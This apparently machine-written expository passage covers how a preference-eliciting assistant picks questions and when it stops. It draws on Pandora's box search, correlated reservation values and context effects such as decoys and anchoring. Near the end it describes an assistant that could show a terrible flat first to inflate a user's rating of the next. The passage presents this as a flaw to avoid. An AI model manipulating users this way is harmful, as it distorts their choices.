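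ALEC starts with a set of comparisons that links all the options, directly or through others. It then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate every option's value from the answers so far and rank the options.
2. Stop if the risk that the current leader is too far below the best option is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option that she has not yet compared it with.

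If she has already compared the leader with every other option, the program continues with the second-ranked option. The ranking, including the leader, can change after each answer.

The recommended settings stop the questions when there is at most a 10% probability of losing more than 5% of the best option's value. The program does not calculate this probability exactly. It adds up, over all the other options j, the probability that j is better than the leader L by more than the tolerance. The sum is

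Σ F( −(x_L − x_j + d) / (s√R_j) )

where x_L and x_j are the estimated logarithms of the values, and d is the tolerance on the same logarithmic scale, about 0.051 for a loss of 5%. The estimated noise in a single answer is s, and R_j measures how uncertain the difference between L and j remains after the comparisons so far. F is the cumulative probability of Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but allows for uncertainty about the noise itself.

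The sum can only overstate the risk, because it counts a case twice if two options are both better than the leader. It also remains valid when earlier answers determine the next question. Chains of comparisons help reduce R_j, but Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that a direct comparison of two options is the best single question for reducing the uncertainty between them.

Published judgements about seven drinks illustrate the method. Comparing all pairs would take 21 questions. After six initial comparisons, water leads, and the probability that another drink is better is at most 35%. This bound falls to 14% after one more question and to 5% after a second. The program can therefore stop after eight questions, even with no tolerance for loss.

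The main tests used simulated answers, with 11 or 15 options and three levels of noise. Each run started with one comparison per option and could add up to two more per option. On average, the stopping rule saved 11% to 36% of these additional comparisons, or 8% to 24% of all comparisons. It saved the most when answers were consistent. The rule ended 28% to 70% of the runs, and the others continued to the maximum.

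Among the runs that the bound ended, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%, just under the intended limit of 10%. That maximum comes from the case with 15 options and the most noise, where the statistical uncertainty extends up to 13.5%. When the program started with a more optimistic assumption about the noise, it stopped earlier, and the share rose to over 17% in the noisiest cases. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the program models the user's mistakes.

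Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested ALEC with simulated users, not live ones. The simulated users made independent errors of the same average size in every comparison and never got tired. The researchers name a study with real decision makers as the main next step.

Even with the stopping rule, the program asked an average of 25 questions in the easiest case and about 42 in the hardest. A company choosing a major supplier might accept that many, but few people would answer 42 questions about 15 flats. The user's tolerance for loss doesn't prevent this, because the rule doesn't compare the value of the next answer with the effort of giving it.

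## When one answer changes beliefs about several candidates

So far, the answer to a question has changed the assistant's beliefs only about the candidates it asked about. But a person's tastes usually affect several candidates at once. Someone who dislikes trains, for example, will probably turn down several flats for that reason.

### Reservation values that go out of date

Suppose the assistant has also found a flat beside a railway viaduct. It has the same prior as the station flat, 90 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, so at a question cost of 2 both have a reservation value of 85. The canal flat is still available at 70. If the person says she values the station flat at only 40, the chance that she would love the viaduct flat drops from 40% to, say, 5%. The viaduct flat's reservation value σ now solves 0.05 × (90 − σ) = 2, which gives σ = 50. This is below 70, so the assistant should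 stop and book the canal flat. If it still used the old value of 85, it would ask about the viaduct flat, for an average gain of 1 point at a question cost of 2.

A bad answer about one candidate can also suggest that another is better than expected. In an extreme case, two candidates are worth w and 1 − w, where w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each question costs 0.08, and the fallback is worth 0. The index rule treats the candidates separately, giving each a uniform prior and a reservation value of 0.6, so it asks about the second whenever the first is worth less than 0.6. But the first answer has already revealed both values. Under this rule, the person gets the better candidate, worth 0.75 on average, after an average of 1.6 questions, for a net value of 0.622. An assistant that knows the two values sum to 1 asks once and picks the better candidate, for an average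 net value of 0.67.

Part of the difference comes from the freedom to choose a candidate without asking about it:

| Result after costs | Must ask before choosing | May choose without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 0.622 | 0.654 |
| Uses the link | 0.632 | 0.67 |

If the assistant must ask about a candidate before choosing it, a second question gives it no information but allows it to choose the second candidate. Being able to choose that candidate is worth 0.08 only when w is below 0.46. The link between the candidates and the freedom to choose without asking are worth more together than separately, because the assistant can immediately act on what it has inferred.

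Each candidate has the same prior and cost here as it would if the two were unrelated, but the best plan is different. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Staged Pandora's Box* that even the best first question can differ between two such cases. So no rule based only on each candidate's own prior and cost can be optimal for every kind of link between candidates.

Asking about a candidate may be worthwhile even if the assistant would never choose it. Suppose the person once stayed in a tiny studio by the tracks, so a question about it costs only 0.5. The studio would be worth 50 to her if she doesn't mind trains and 20 if she does. Its reservation value is about 49, far below the canal flat's 70, so under the index rule the assistant never asks about it. But if her view of trains also determines whether she would love the station flat, asking about the studio gains the same 8 points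 as asking about the station flat, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 2.

Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, say the main difficulty that correlation adds is that the searcher has to balance finding a good box quickly against learning quickly about the boxes still closed. In Weitzman's problem, opening a box serves only the first purpose.

### Asking about a feature

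The studio is useful only because it reveals what the person thinks of trains, so the assistant could ask her about trains directly. A common way to model such questions is linear utility, in which each feature of a candidate adds or subtracts a number of points that depends on the person. One answer about a feature then changes the assistant's beliefs about every candidate that has it.

Suppose every flat is worth 60 points plus the points for its features. Being near a station adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability, and being on the top floor independently does the same. Two flats are left, both on the top floor, but only one is near a station. Each has an expected value of 60, and the assistant may choose either without asking about it.

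| Question | Value of information | After a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does she like living near a station? | 10 | 8 |
| What is the flat near the station worth to her? | 5 | 3 |
| What is the other flat worth to her? | 0 | −2 |
| Does she like living on the top floor? | 0 | −2 |

If she likes living near a station, the assistant picks that flat, which is then worth 80 on average. If she doesn't, it picks the other, worth 60. The average is 70, a gain of 10.

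Asking her to value the flat near the station gains only half as much because her answer depends on two tastes. If she values it at 60, she may like stations and dislike top floors, or the reverse, and the assistant can't tell which. It could then ask about the other flat. That plan also gains 10 points but takes 1.5 questions on average instead of one.

The question about the top floor removes as much uncertainty about her tastes as the question about the station, but the answer can't help her choose between the flats because both are on the top floor. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to methods that choose the most informative question, because often only a small part of what a program could learn about someone affects the recommendation.

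Asking her which of the two flats she prefers would also gain 10 points, because they differ only in their distance from a station. More generally, Viappiani and Boutilier's argument about shortlists applies to any single yes-or-no question with an exact answer, including one about a feature. So a yes-or-no question about a feature can be better than every request to value a single flat, but it can be better than the best comparison only if the feature question is easier to answer.

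It often is easier, because she can say whether she minds trains without reading two sets of details. Vendrov and colleagues propose comparing items described by only a few features, because comparing complete items can be burdensome or, in a spoken conversation, impractical. Their program also has to find good questions among millions of items, too many to check every pair. It treats the features as continuous quantities and adjusts them step by step to raise the value of information. For questions about complete items, it then replaces the resulting imaginary items with the nearest real ones. Like most such programs, it looks only one question ahead.

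However, feature questions depend on the linear model. The person may dislike trains only if the bedroom faces the tracks, so her general answer would be misleading about a flat that faces a courtyard. Vendrov and colleagues acknowledge that linearity may be too restrictive for the properties listed in a catalogue. Linearity is less restrictive for features that a program learns from users' behaviour, but these usually have no name, so the assistant can't easily ask about them.

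### What theory guarantees

Since the index rule is no longer optimal, researchers have looked for fast methods that always come within a fixed factor of the best plan. Nearly all of their results concern a version in which each box contains a price, and the searcher tries to minimize the price it pays plus the cost of opening boxes. This is equivalent to maximizing value minus cost when the method is exact, but the two versions differ greatly when the method is only approximately optimal.

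Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) gave the first such guarantee in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*. Their method's total cost is at most 9.22 times that of the best fixed-order plan, which sets the order of the boxes in advance but lets the searcher decide when to stop based on what has been found so far.

In *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Gergatsouli and Tzamos then showed that a version of Weitzman's rule does better. After each box, the searcher updates its beliefs and recalculates every reservation value. If the searcher uses only the fact that the last price was not good enough to stop, the total cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best fixed-order plan. If it uses the exact price, the proven limit is 5.828 times. The second limit is weaker, but this doesn't mean that exact updates work worse in practice.

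A searcher also can't learn exact updates from past examples alone, because there are so many possible combinations of prices that the same one may never occur twice. An assistant therefore needs a model of how tastes are linked, such as the linear one, to use a person's exact answers.

Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, reduced the factor to 4. No fast method can improve on this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

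A factor of 4 is a weak guarantee for someone looking for a flat. To turn values into prices, suppose a perfect flat is worth 100 points and each flat's price is the number of points it falls short of that. If the best fixed-order plan earns 80 points after costs, its total price is 20. The guarantee allows a total price of 80, so the assistant might earn only 20 points, although booking the canal flat at once would earn 70. The guarantee also depends on the arbitrary choice of 100. If no flat can be worth more than 90 and the assistant measures from there, the same plan has a total price of 10. The guarantee then allows a total price of 40, so the assistant earns at least 50 points.

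No comparable guarantee is possible for value minus cost. Chawla and colleagues proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always achieve a fixed fraction of the best net result, however small the fraction. This holds even if the comparison is with a plan that opens a fixed set of boxes and takes the best prize. Because the net result is the difference between two amounts, a little extra spending can remove much of it. A plan that finds a prize worth 80 and spends 78 on questions earns 2, and spending one more point halves that. In the proof, there is usually no prize, and finding the smallest set of boxes that contains a prize in every other case is a well-known hard problem. A fast method opens slightly too many boxes, which uses up nearly all of the small profit.

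The comparison with fixed-order plans also leaves out the benefit of using each answer to choose the next question, which matters when candidates are linked. Suppose a person's answer about one flat would identify which of nineteen others is perfect for her, while an answer about any of those nineteen reveals only whether that flat is the perfect one. A fixed-order plan that goes through the nineteen needs ten questions on average. An assistant that can change the order needs two questions, one about the first flat and one about the flat that her answer identifies.

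Competing with plans that can change their order is harder. Chawla and colleagues (2021) show that it is about as hard as finding the quickest series of tests to identify one of m equally likely possibilities. The best fast methods they know of guarantee a result within a factor of the best such plan that grows roughly with the logarithm of m. It is an open question whether a fast method can guarantee a constant factor. They also study a special case that suits an assistant with a few types of user, such as people who mind noise and people who don't. If values are independent within each type, the assistant only has to work out the person's type and then apply Weitzman's rule for that type. These results, too, are for minimizing price plus cost.

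### Recalculating after every answer

In practice, an assistant can keep the index rule but recalculate the remaining reservation values from its updated beliefs after each answer. In the example with w and 1 − w, this gives the correct cutoff of 0.46 if the assistant must ask before choosing.

Normal distributions make the update simple. Suppose two candidates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ (rho) between their values. After an exact answer a about the first, the second has mean ρa and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.6 and a question costs 0.1, the second candidate's reservation value becomes

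σ = 0.6a + 0.62.

When candidates are positively linked, a good answer about one can be a reason to ask about another. Before the answer about the first candidate, the second candidate's σ was 0.90. If the first turns out to be worth −1, σ drops to 0.02, and the assistant should stop if it has a fallback worth more than 0.02. If the first is worth 1.2, σ rises to 1.34. Under the original index rule, the assistant would stop because 1.2 is above 0.90, but it should now ask about the second candidate because 1.34 is above 1.2.

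Atsidakou and colleagues learn to predict reservation values from descriptions, but their method assumes that values are independent within each search, so it doesn't use one answer to update beliefs about other candidates.

Xie and colleagues studied the recalculated rule in model tuning, where similar settings tend to give similar results. The program could compare its best result with the reservation values from either before or after the latest update. They chose the updated values, which also worked better in their tests.

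They prove that the rule does at least as well, on average, as stopping after the first evaluation. Before every further evaluation, the expected improvement is at least the cost, so no step loses anything on average. The result also limits the average length of the search. If the best flat on a list is worth 20 points more on average than the first one, and each question costs 2, the average total cost is at most 22, or 11 questions including the first. But a rule with this guarantee can still do much worse than the best plan.

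In tests, none of which involved people, the rule did better than its guarantee requires. On simulated problems with eight adjustable settings, where the program's model of the links was correct, the rule came close to the best stopping time in hindsight. Xie and colleagues also compared seven stopping rules on 35 real tuning tasks at three cost levels. When the reservation values also determined the order, their rule ranked among the top three on 21 to 26 tasks and first on 7 to 10. On two of three image datasets in another benchmark, simpler rules did better, including one that stops after five evaluations without improvement.

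Vu and colleagues bound how much the recalculated rule can lose because of the links. If the assistant must ask before choosing and knows the true joint distribution, the loss is at most 2Hε, where H is the largest number of questions it could ask. One answer can change the value of being able to ask about each of the other candidates, and ε is an upper limit on the average total size of these changes, whatever the person has said so far.

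For the two railway flats, being able to ask about the viaduct flat is worth 6 points at first. That falls to zero if she rejects the station flat, which she does 60% of the time. If she loves the station flat, the viaduct flat can't improve on it, so that answer adds nothing to ε. ε is therefore 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and the bound is 2 × 2 × 3.6 = 14.4 points, although the recalculated rule actually loses nothing here. ε is zero when candidates are independent, so the bound is useful mainly when the links between them are weak and the list is short.

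An assistant may not know how the candidates are linked. *Pandora's Box Reopened* takes a worst-case approach that allows for every possible link. When each box holds either a fixed prize or nothing, at most one box holds a prize in the worst case. If there are many boxes with similar costs, the searcher hardly ever starts, because it doesn't know where to look. This is too pessimistic for most searches on a person's behalf, because someone who loves one flat will probably like similar ones.

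### Questions that are useful only together

Even with recalculated reservation values, the stopping test evaluates each question on its own, so it can end the questioning too early when one answer would make another question more useful.

Suppose the person can take the canal flat, which is worth 70 to her, and the assistant finds a flat in a shared house by the railway. The new flat is worth 100 to her if she minds neither the trains nor the shared kitchen, and 20 otherwise. Each has a 50% chance of bothering her, independently of the other. Studying the full details and judging the flat would cost her 8 points, while answering a short question about either the trains or the kitchen would cost 2.

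Judging the flat itself has a value of information of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, less than its cost. The train question seems useless, because even if she doesn't mind trains, the flat's expected value is only 60 and the assistant still books the canal flat. The same is true of the kitchen question. The one-step rule therefore stops.

But the assistant could first ask whether she minds trains, and ask about the kitchen only if she doesn't. This loses 3 points on average and gains 7.5, so she is 4.5 points better off.

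*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* provides a test for such cases. Whenever the one-step rule would stop, the program calculates

(g₁ − c) + E[max(g₂ − c, 0)]

for a possible next question, where g₁ is that question's own value of information and g₂ is the highest value of information of any question after the answer. If the result is positive, the program asks the first question and then reassesses. For the question about trains, g₁ is 0, and g₂ is 15 if she doesn't mind them, so the result is −2 + 0.5 × 13 = 4.5. In Boutilier's ring of six items, the test would recommend a first question as long as each question cost less than about 0.05.

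With twenty possible yes-or-no questions, the test requires about 800 calculations instead of 20, which is easy for a computer. If the program's beliefs are right, applying the test whenever the program is about to stop never lowers the expected result. The test can still miss useful combinations of three or more questions. If the shared flat also had to have quiet neighbours, again with a 50% chance, no two answers would change the booking, so the program would stop. Asking up to three questions would add an average of 3.75 points, minus 3.5 for the questions themselves, so stopping would lose only 0.25 points.

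The paper compares the two-step test with the one-step rule on recorded training runs from three benchmarks. The two-step test did better on two of the three when evaluation costs were low. When they were high, the one-step rule did about as well in most settings. A higher cost makes later questions less worthwhile and increases the shortfall they have to make up. So if the one-step rule stops too early at one cost, it also stops too early at any lower cost where it still stops. An assistant therefore has the most reason to look two questions ahead when its questions are short and the choice matters a lot.

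## When an answer depends on what else was shown

A good flat can look dull an hour after an excellent one. If the person then rates it lower than she would have on another day, the assistant needs to know whether she is using a stricter scale or actually likes the flat less. The index rule can still work if her scale is stricter, but not if she likes the flat less, because then the order of the questions has changed the prize.

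### A lower rating or a less valuable flat

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and a typical flat is worth 0.5. The person first sees a flat worth 0.9 to her, and then one that would be worth 0.8 if she saw it on its own. The first flat exceeds a typical one by 0.4, and her rating of the second falls by 0.3 times that excess, or 0.12, to 0.68.

If this is only a reporting effect, she would enjoy living in the second flat as much as before. An assistant that knows the size of the effect can add back the 0.12 and recover the true value of 0.8. Every reservation value stays the same, and the index rule is still optimal.

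But perhaps the first flat had high ceilings, and she would miss them every day in the second. The second flat is then worth 0.68 to her, and adding 0.12 would be a mistake. If she had seen the flats in the opposite order, the flat without high ceilings would be worth 0.8 and the flat with them 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81, so the best flat she could end up with would be worth 0.81 instead of 0.9.

The reservation value σ of the second flat now depends on the value of the first. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and a question cost of 0.02, σ is 0.8. If the first flat turns out to be worth x and the change is real, σ becomes 0.8 − 0.3(x − 0.5).

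| | Reporting effect | Real change in worth |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the second flat after a rating of 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| σ of the second flat after a first flat worth 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| σ of the second flat after a first flat worth 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Stop if the first flat is worth at least | 0.8 | 0.73 |

If the first flat is worth 0.76, the assistant should ask about the second under a reporting effect, because asking gains 0.029 on average, more than the cost. Under a real change, asking gains only 0.013, so the assistant should stop. Reservation values also go out of date when tastes are linked, but in that case each flat's value doesn't depend on the order. Under a real change it does, so no single σ per flat can be right for every order.

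*DeepHalo* (2026), a model of choices from a set, covers both cases with one formula. It splits an option's utility into a fixed part, a part for each other option on display, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. The second flat has a fixed part of 0.8 and a part of −0.12 for the first flat's presence. With twenty flats on display, each flat would have about 524,000 parts, so an assistant could realistically estimate only the effects of individual flats, not of pairs or larger groups. The formula fits her answers equally well whether the −0.12 is a quirk of her scale or a loss she would feel, so the assistant needs other evidence to tell which it is.

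*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models a pure reporting effect in AI systems that accept or reject a series of items. Each item has a fixed quality, and the judge's rating is that quality plus a shift that depends on the judge's earlier ratings. The shift doesn't depend on which item comes next, so any item shown at that point would get the same shift. Whether people's ratings shift this evenly is an empirical question.

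### Choosing among three options

The best-known context effects concern choices from a set. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when the set also contains a decoy, a similar option that is clearly worse. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a classic experiment by Simonson and Tversky. When people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, 36% took the pen. When the researchers added a plain pen, hardly anyone chose it, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%.

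In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the middle one more popular. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, finds that both effects reliably change how often people choose one original option relative to the other, but have weak effects on an option's share of all choices.

Researchers have disputed for over a decade whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), by Yang and Lynn, reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. The effect was much smaller when the options were presented with pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions. In the same year, Frederick and colleagues failed to find it with pictures of everyday products, including a choice between apples and oranges with a mouldy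 apple as the decoy.

Defenders replied that the effect can occur only if people notice that the decoy is worse than its neighbour, and that a repulsive decoy is a poor test. In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, a review of 460 tests of 15 context effects, Lang (2026) adds that neither critical team made people pay for what they chose. Most other studies didn't either. Compared with hypothetical purchases, real ones strengthened the attraction effect in one study and weakened the compromise effect in two.

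The largest recent test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports the effect. The researchers fixed their design before collecting data and recruited 2,293 people online. Most participants made 12 choices, each among three products such as apartments or laptops. The researchers measured how often people chose the option the decoy favoured, out of all choices of either that option or its rival. This share would be 50% without an attraction effect. They found a robust effect across their conditions, and the share was 61.7% for walking shoes. The effect was weaker when graphs replaced numbers, and strongest when the decoy came first on the page and the favoured option second.

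The effect differs widely between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the favoured option 52% of the time on average, but individual shares ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven differed significantly from 50%, and two of them chose the favoured option less than half the time. Subtracting an average effect would make the estimates for people like those two worse.

The logistic choice model gives a rough conversion of these shares into points. With the earlier γ of 0.1 per point, a share of 52% corresponds to a shift of 0.8 points in a flat's apparent value, and 61.7% to 4.8 points. A decoy could therefore shift a flat's apparent value by more than the 2 points deducted for asking about it. The effect appears most reliably in numerical displays, such as a list of flats with rents and floor areas.

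Experience may make people less susceptible to the attraction effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found the effect in real wine purchases in the UK, and it was far weaker among customers who bought wine often, though these customers may differ from others in more than experience. Lang lists one study in which product knowledge weakened the effect and another in which having a sample to try did, but three other studies of knowledge found mixed results or no clear difference.

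### Ratings given together, in sequence or after an anchor

Some features are hard to judge without a comparison. A reading of 58 decibels in the bedroom means little to most people until they see that another flat has 41. A person's preference can reverse depending on whether she sees the options together, which psychologists call joint evaluation, or one at a time, which they call separate evaluation.

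In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score translations from 0 to 100, with one to four versions on the screen. The same translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. Its position on the screen made very little difference.

Showing several versions together affected scores more than which versions were shown. All ten translation sources scored 1.6 to 6.5 points higher on average when three versions appeared together than when each appeared alone. The human translations ranked fifth when judged alone and third when judged in threes. An assistant that compares a rating given alone with one given side by side could therefore be off by more than any single neighbouring version would shift a rating. The effects may be larger for matters of taste, because translations contain errors that an expert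 can find.

There is less evidence here about contrast between successive ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported scoring texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. This matches the direction assumed in the flat example, but it is one person's impression. Lang also describes a background contrast effect, in which people learn a trade-off between price and quality from one set of products, and this influences their choice from the next.

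Anchoring has the opposite direction, because the answer moves towards something shown earlier. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people took part in a preregistered study of estimates with known true values. When they saw an irrelevant number before the relevant information, their estimates lay on average 51% of the way from that number to the truth. When they saw the number afterwards, the figure was 68%. (The paper gives the standardized difference as 0.52, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.8.)

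An assistant can create an anchor by describing a flat before asking about it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of products together with user reviews. The summaries influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. If the assistant calls the station flat "a bargain for commuters" and then asks what the person thinks, the answer partly reflects the assistant's own opinion.

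Contrast and anchoring can both be present, so an assistant can't assume that showing an excellent flat first always lowers a person's rating of the next one. It would have to learn both the direction and the size of the shift.

### Answers given to AI systems

Recent studies of people's answers about AI output find that order has small effects and wording has larger ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people stated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. Moving a quality to another position in the list changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that when people were shopping, listing a product first changed their choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while promotional messages changed them by a significant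 9.9 points.

Language models can be far more sensitive to the order of options. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model in the same study, favoured the first product by 90 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that builds its priors from simulated people should shuffle the options it shows them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared how harmful the same person rated requests that had the same meaning but different wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. Some of this difference is probably random inconsistency, but the comparison didn't include requests repeated word for word, which would have helped measure how much.

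The wording of the question also matters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the question they asked people comparing two sequences of actions. In some settings, this significantly changed which sequences people preferred.

People can even accept a preference they never stated. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. The rate was lower, at 67%, in comparable experiments on moral attitudes, so people may notice more often when they care about the subject. Even so, if a person says yes to "you prefer quiet flats, right?", that is weak evidence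 that the assistant's summary is correct.

Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. If the same happens with flats, an assistant that records an answer wrongly and repeats it to the person may change what she wants, and her later answers would then agree with the mistake.

Sometimes a person has not formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes features that a person can answer questions about at once, features that she must see in examples, and features that need a technical explanation. The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and answer questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and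 in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success and did not check whether people still held it later.

For such features, an assistant should show a candidate or explain the feature before asking about the user's preference. In the simulated shopping tasks that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When the simulated user's preferences were still forming, the user picked the right item 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation.

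### Waiting for a better moment to ask

Even if a flat's worth never changes, the person may be able to judge it better at some times than at others. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, modelled this for a program that controls a home's heating. The program might ask a resident how much money she would have to save to accept a room one degree warmer or cooler. The question is easier to answer if she is in similar conditions now, or was recently.

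Their formula for the standard deviation of the error in her answer is

s = a + b × [d(x₀, x₁) + m]

where x₀ and x₁ are the two situations she compares and d is the distance between them, such as the difference in temperature and time of year. The term m measures how far both situations are from her experience. To calculate it, the program adds the distances from a past or present situation to x₀ and x₁, and multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with the time since she experienced it. It then takes the smallest result. The constants a and b set the minimum error and how quickly the error grows with distance. The cost of a question has the same form, plus an extra amount when the two situations are nearly alike, because near ties are harder to judge.

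In simulations with weather data from Austin, Texas, the program could ask one question an hour for 1,000 hours. It asked only when the value of information exceeded the cost.

| Way of asking | Average total reward after question costs |
|---|---|
| Never ask and leave the heating alone | $514 |
| Ask every hour | $664 |
| Ask every hour for the first 200 hours | $861 |
| Ask when the value of information exceeds the cost | $892 |
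| Know the preferences from the start | $1,248 |

The value-of-information rule asked roughly 180 questions. In a longer test, the season changed from winter to summer and back. The program asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it already had the answers it needed.

The questions from the program that chose when to ask cost 32 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for the program that asked every hour, so most of the advantage came from skipping useless questions rather than from asking when questions cost less. Perrault and Boutilier chose the constants themselves and simulated users who followed the formula, so the results don't show how quickly real people's judgement fades.

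The best time to ask about the station flat might be just after the person has spent a night in a hotel beside a railway. Suppose she would be right 75% of the time if the assistant asked today, and 95% of the time after that trip. As before, an answer with 75% accuracy isn't worth the 2 points lost by asking. Asking after the trip would gain 6.7 points, or 4.7 after subtracting those 2. The assistant should wait if waiting would lose her less than 4.7 points, for example because someone else might take the flat.

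The trip also raises the station flat's reservation value from 68.9, just below the canal flat's 70, to 81.5. So an order fixed at the start can become wrong even if no flat's worth changes. Perrault and Boutilier show that the assistant may need to plan for this by creating a situation in which she can answer. In one of their examples, the only useful question can be asked only in a place that the assistant is penalized for going to, and an assistant that never goes there does arbitrarily badly. For a flat, the equivalent is arranging a viewing. But planning visits and questions together is usually intractable, so their program again plans only one question ahead.

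### Correcting for context

The assistant can measure the shift by also asking about a fixed reference option. Suppose it asks about the person's current home, which it knows to be worth 0.6, each time it asks about a new flat. After seeing the flat worth 0.9, she rates her home 0.48 and the second flat 0.68. She still rates the second flat 0.2 higher than her home, so the assistant adds 0.2 to 0.6 and correctly infers that the second flat is worth 0.8.

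This works only if both ratings shift equally. People know their own homes well, and the wine purchases suggest that judgements of familiar things may be less sensitive to context. If she still rates her home 0.6, the method gives 0.68 for the second flat and makes no correction. A flat she viewed once last month may be a better reference. The extra rating also adds to the cost of every question.

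Written descriptions of the scale are a less demanding kind of reference. Zouhar and colleagues gave translators a description for each range of scores, along with clearer guidelines and a tutorial. In a small test, the average disagreement between two translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. When asking about flats, the assistant could say that a score of 80 means "I would sign today".

Randomising the order works well when many people rate the same options, because the shifts average out, but one person sees only one order. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shift in her rating of the second flat has a standard deviation of 0.087, and randomising only makes that shift unpredictable. Randomising also gives up the advantage of asking first about the candidate with the highest reservation value.

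Shuffling identical-looking candidates also doesn't remove the bias that comes from stopping. The assistant asks about a second flat only if the first was worth less than 0.8, and such flats are worth 0.4 on average. The second flat therefore usually follows a disappointing one, and the person rates it 0.03 too high on average. The assistant has to correct for what the person actually saw.

Another remedy is to repeat the question in a new context. If she rates the second flat 0.68 straight after the splendid one and 0.8 a week later, the drop was temporary. But if each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the assistant would need about six such pairs of answers to distinguish a shift of 0.12 from chance. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it.

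In a final side-by-side check, she compares the two leading candidates in the same context. Suppose the first flat is worth 0.80 and she rates the second 0.76. If the contrast effect lowered her rating, the second is worth 0.85. If the assistant thinks the effect is as likely as not, the second flat has an expected value of 0.805, barely above the first. A correct comparison would raise the expected value of the choice to 0.825, a gain of 0.02, which equals the question cost in this example. The check is worth making when the contrast effect could reverse the choice, but not as a routine.

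The assistant should leave a clearly worse third flat out of the check, since it could act as a decoy. It also shouldn't try to avoid comparisons by showing just one flat, because Lang reports that people are less likely to buy a product offered on its own.

### When separate and joint answers conflict

Suppose the person rates the station flat higher when she sees each flat alone, but picks the canal flat when she sees them together. The answer the assistant should follow depends partly on whether people discover their preferences or construct them.

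If preferences are discovered, each flat has a fixed worth to her and both answers are measurements of it. The assistant should trust the one she gave under better conditions. A joint answer is better for features such as noise, which she would notice every night but can't judge from a single reading. The separate answer may be better for small differences, such as a slightly newer kitchen, that stand out side by side but would matter little once she lived in one of the flats. So the assistant should ask which feature changed her mind.

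If people construct preferences while answering, there may be no earlier preference for the answers to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* takes this view of many judgements, but it places judgements on a spectrum and accepts that some preferences are stable. Someone who picks the station flat in three contexts out of four may have a real but weak preference for it. The assistant could then average her answers over the contexts she is likely to meet, or show her that her answers conflict and let her make a considered decision, which creates the preference on the view that preferences are constructed.

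The evidence doesn't settle whether people construct or discover their preferences in all choices. The attraction effect was weaker among frequent wine buyers, which fits the idea that people learn what they like, but settled habits could produce the same pattern. The experiments in which false feedback changed later choices support the view that people construct their preferences, at least weakly held ones. When someone is choosing a home, their reaction after a viewing is probably better evidence than either answer they gave from a screen.

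Treating every change in worth as real also gives the assistant a bad incentive. In the example with a real change, showing a flat worth 0.1 first would raise the value of the next one by 0.12, at an inspection cost of only 0.02. An assistant that maximized the person's value at the moment of choice would therefore start with a terrible flat to make the next one seem better. It can avoid this by using what a flat will be worth to her after she has moved in and her memory of the other viewings has faded.

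## Pricing a question and choosing between asking and acting

The examples so far use an assumed question cost, usually 2 points. An assistant has to estimate this cost, and as the houseboat example shows, an error of one point can change which question it should ask first.

### What a question costs

A question takes time to read, think about and answer. It can also interrupt the person, delay the choice, irritate her or ask for something she would rather keep private. *Proactive Service Agents* gives interruption, questioning, loss of privacy and mistaken actions separate costs, each with its own weight, and subtracts them all from the benefit to the user. Separate costs are useful because they vary independently. For example, "How much do you earn?" takes seconds to answer but may be very unwelcome.

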